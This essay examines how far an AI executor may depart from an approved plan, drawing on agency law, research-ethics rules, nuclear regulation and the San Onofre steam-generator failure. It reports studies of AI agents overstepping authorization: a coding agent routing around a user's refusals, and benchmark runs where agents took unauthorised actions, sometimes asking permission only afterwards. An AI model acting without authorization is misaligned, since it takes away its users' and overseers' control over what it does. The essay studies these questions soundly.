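People who act for others rarely have to ask about every change. In US law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that courts often cite, gives agents implied authority to do what is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives. This authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands those objectives when deciding what to do. An assistant whose usual courier is closed can normally send the parcel with another one. The *Restatement* doesn't treat a computer program as an agent, so it can apply to an AI executor only by analogy.

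This rule suits the case where the engineer is asleep and the plan doesn't cover a failed link. It also works better than exact-version approval when the situation changes. An assistant who learns that the recipient has moved can't reasonably believe the principal still wants the parcel to go to the old address, even though the instructions haven't changed. A principal who wants the agent to have less discretion can say so, because an agent can't reasonably read permission into an explicit prohibition.

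The weakness is that the executor interprets its own authority, and in trying to finish the job it may too easily conclude that the engineer would want it finished by any available route. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from the coding agent Codex while looking for a bug. The agent stopped asking and tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected the refusals. Refusing to let an agent read a password file might mean "don't read that file" or "don't do anything that needs the password". Salerno and colleagues recommend that developers let users indicate which they mean.

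In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overstep when their instructions leave room for interpretation. They collected 44 reported cases of overstepping and expanded them into AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. An agent that posts the user's code on the forum has overstepped, even if it then finds the right solution.

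The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, depending on the model and its setup. Higher reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. The rate was 19.1% in runs where agents completed the task, so completion did not indicate that an agent had kept to what was authorised.

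More than a third of the overstepping (36.6%) came in tasks where the unauthorised action did no direct harm. An approver who checked only for damage afterwards could miss these cases. These cases are the clearest evidence that agents can preserve what users care about and still act without permission.

Some tasks gave the agent an obstacle, such as software that no longer worked as documented, or a permitted route that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The researchers grouped these with other ordinary pressures, such as vague instructions, so the effect of obstacles alone isn't clear. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% of runs with planted malicious instructions. However, the agents always had an authorised way to finish. An executor whose approved step has failed may not have one, so it could be more tempted to overstep.

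Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. This association may not be causal, since cautious agents may both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user also always refused unauthorised proposals, whereas a real person might click "allow" out of habit. In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both asked and overstepped, it asked only after it had done something unauthorised.

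AI developers also publish documents describing how their models should use discretion. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that it wants models to follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and not to choose which to obey based on a view of what is good for society.

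OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the Spec is now based on faithfulness to human intent, and models should treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of that intent. This is close to discretion within purpose, although OpenAI also sets firm limits and keeps models subject to human oversight.

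Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, is stricter about obstacles. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. An executor that followed the draft would leave the database move unfinished if the engineer had forbidden the backup link. If the engineer had never mentioned the link, the executor would still have to decide whether using it was a workaround or an ordinary repair.

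### When researchers may change an approved study

US federal rules for much of the research on human subjects come close to exact-version approval. After an ethics board approves a study, the researchers must get its approval before making any change, even a minor one. The only exception is a change necessary to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to the participants. A single experienced board member can approve a minor change, which may make the review quicker.

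The exception shows how an executor could act in an emergency with little discretion. When the network link fails, the immediate hazard is that customers can't save anything. The executor could remove that hazard by allowing writes to the old server again, then wait for the engineer. Switching to the backup link would also let customers save eventually, but it isn't needed for that.

If customers can keep using the old server, waiting until morning costs the company much less than the $2,000 in lost orders assumed earlier. The company would lose a night's progress, and the executor would have to copy the data again to include any new records. Waiting this way is possible only until step 6 deletes the old database.

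### Nuclear plants and the San Onofre steam generators

Operators of US nuclear plants have more freedom to make changes. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, lets them depart from the design in a plant's safety report without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), provided the change doesn't require a change to the technical specifications in the plant's licence and passes eight further tests. For example, it must not cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, or make a new type of accident possible. The operator must keep a written evaluation and report its changes to the NRC at least every two years.

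Whether a change needs approval depends on its effects, however many parts it involves, as in the FDA's guidance on modified medical devices. An operator can replace a whole system without asking if the effects are small enough, but may need approval to alter one setting if the effects are large. This avoids the main fault of an edit budget. But an operator who predicts the effects wrongly may also be wrong about whether it needs approval.

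Southern California Edison used this regulation when it replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011. A steam generator uses thousands of thin tubes to transfer heat from the reactor's water to a separate water supply, which turns to steam. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries designed the replacements to do the same job, but each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, used a different alloy and lacked a central support. Edison asked the NRC to approve some related changes to the plant's licence, but concluded that the new design itself didn't need prior approval.

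In January 2012, after about 11 months of operation, a tube in Unit 3 began to leak, and the operators shut the reactor down. Tubes had been vibrating and wearing against each other, and eight of them later failed pressure tests. An NRC inspection team found that Mitsubishi's computer model had underestimated the speed of the steam and water around the tubes by a factor of three to four.

The team also reported that Edison had reviewed the major design changes as 10 CFR 50.59 requires, but did not settle whether some new calculation methods had needed approval. In 2013, after Edison had decided to close both reactors permanently, the NRC cited it for failing to verify the adequacy of the design. The NRC's inspector general reported in 2014 that NRC inspectors had missed an opportunity in 2009 to find weaknesses in Edison's evaluation.

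Requiring prior approval might not have prevented the damage, because the NRC's reviewers would still have had to find the error in the model. But it would have given people outside the project a reason to examine the design before the reactors ran with it. An executor that judges its own repairs by their effects has the same weakness. If it wrongly predicts that a repair is harmless, it will conclude that it doesn't need to ask, so nobody else can correct the prediction.

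The regulation may also have influenced the design. According to Mitsubishi's investigation, engineers considered changes that would have reduced the high proportion of steam around the tubes, one of the conditions that let them vibrate. They rejected these changes for several reasons, including that the design might become harder to justify under 10 CFR 50.59. An executor that has to ask about large repairs but not small ones has a similar incentive to choose a small repair even when a large one would be safer.
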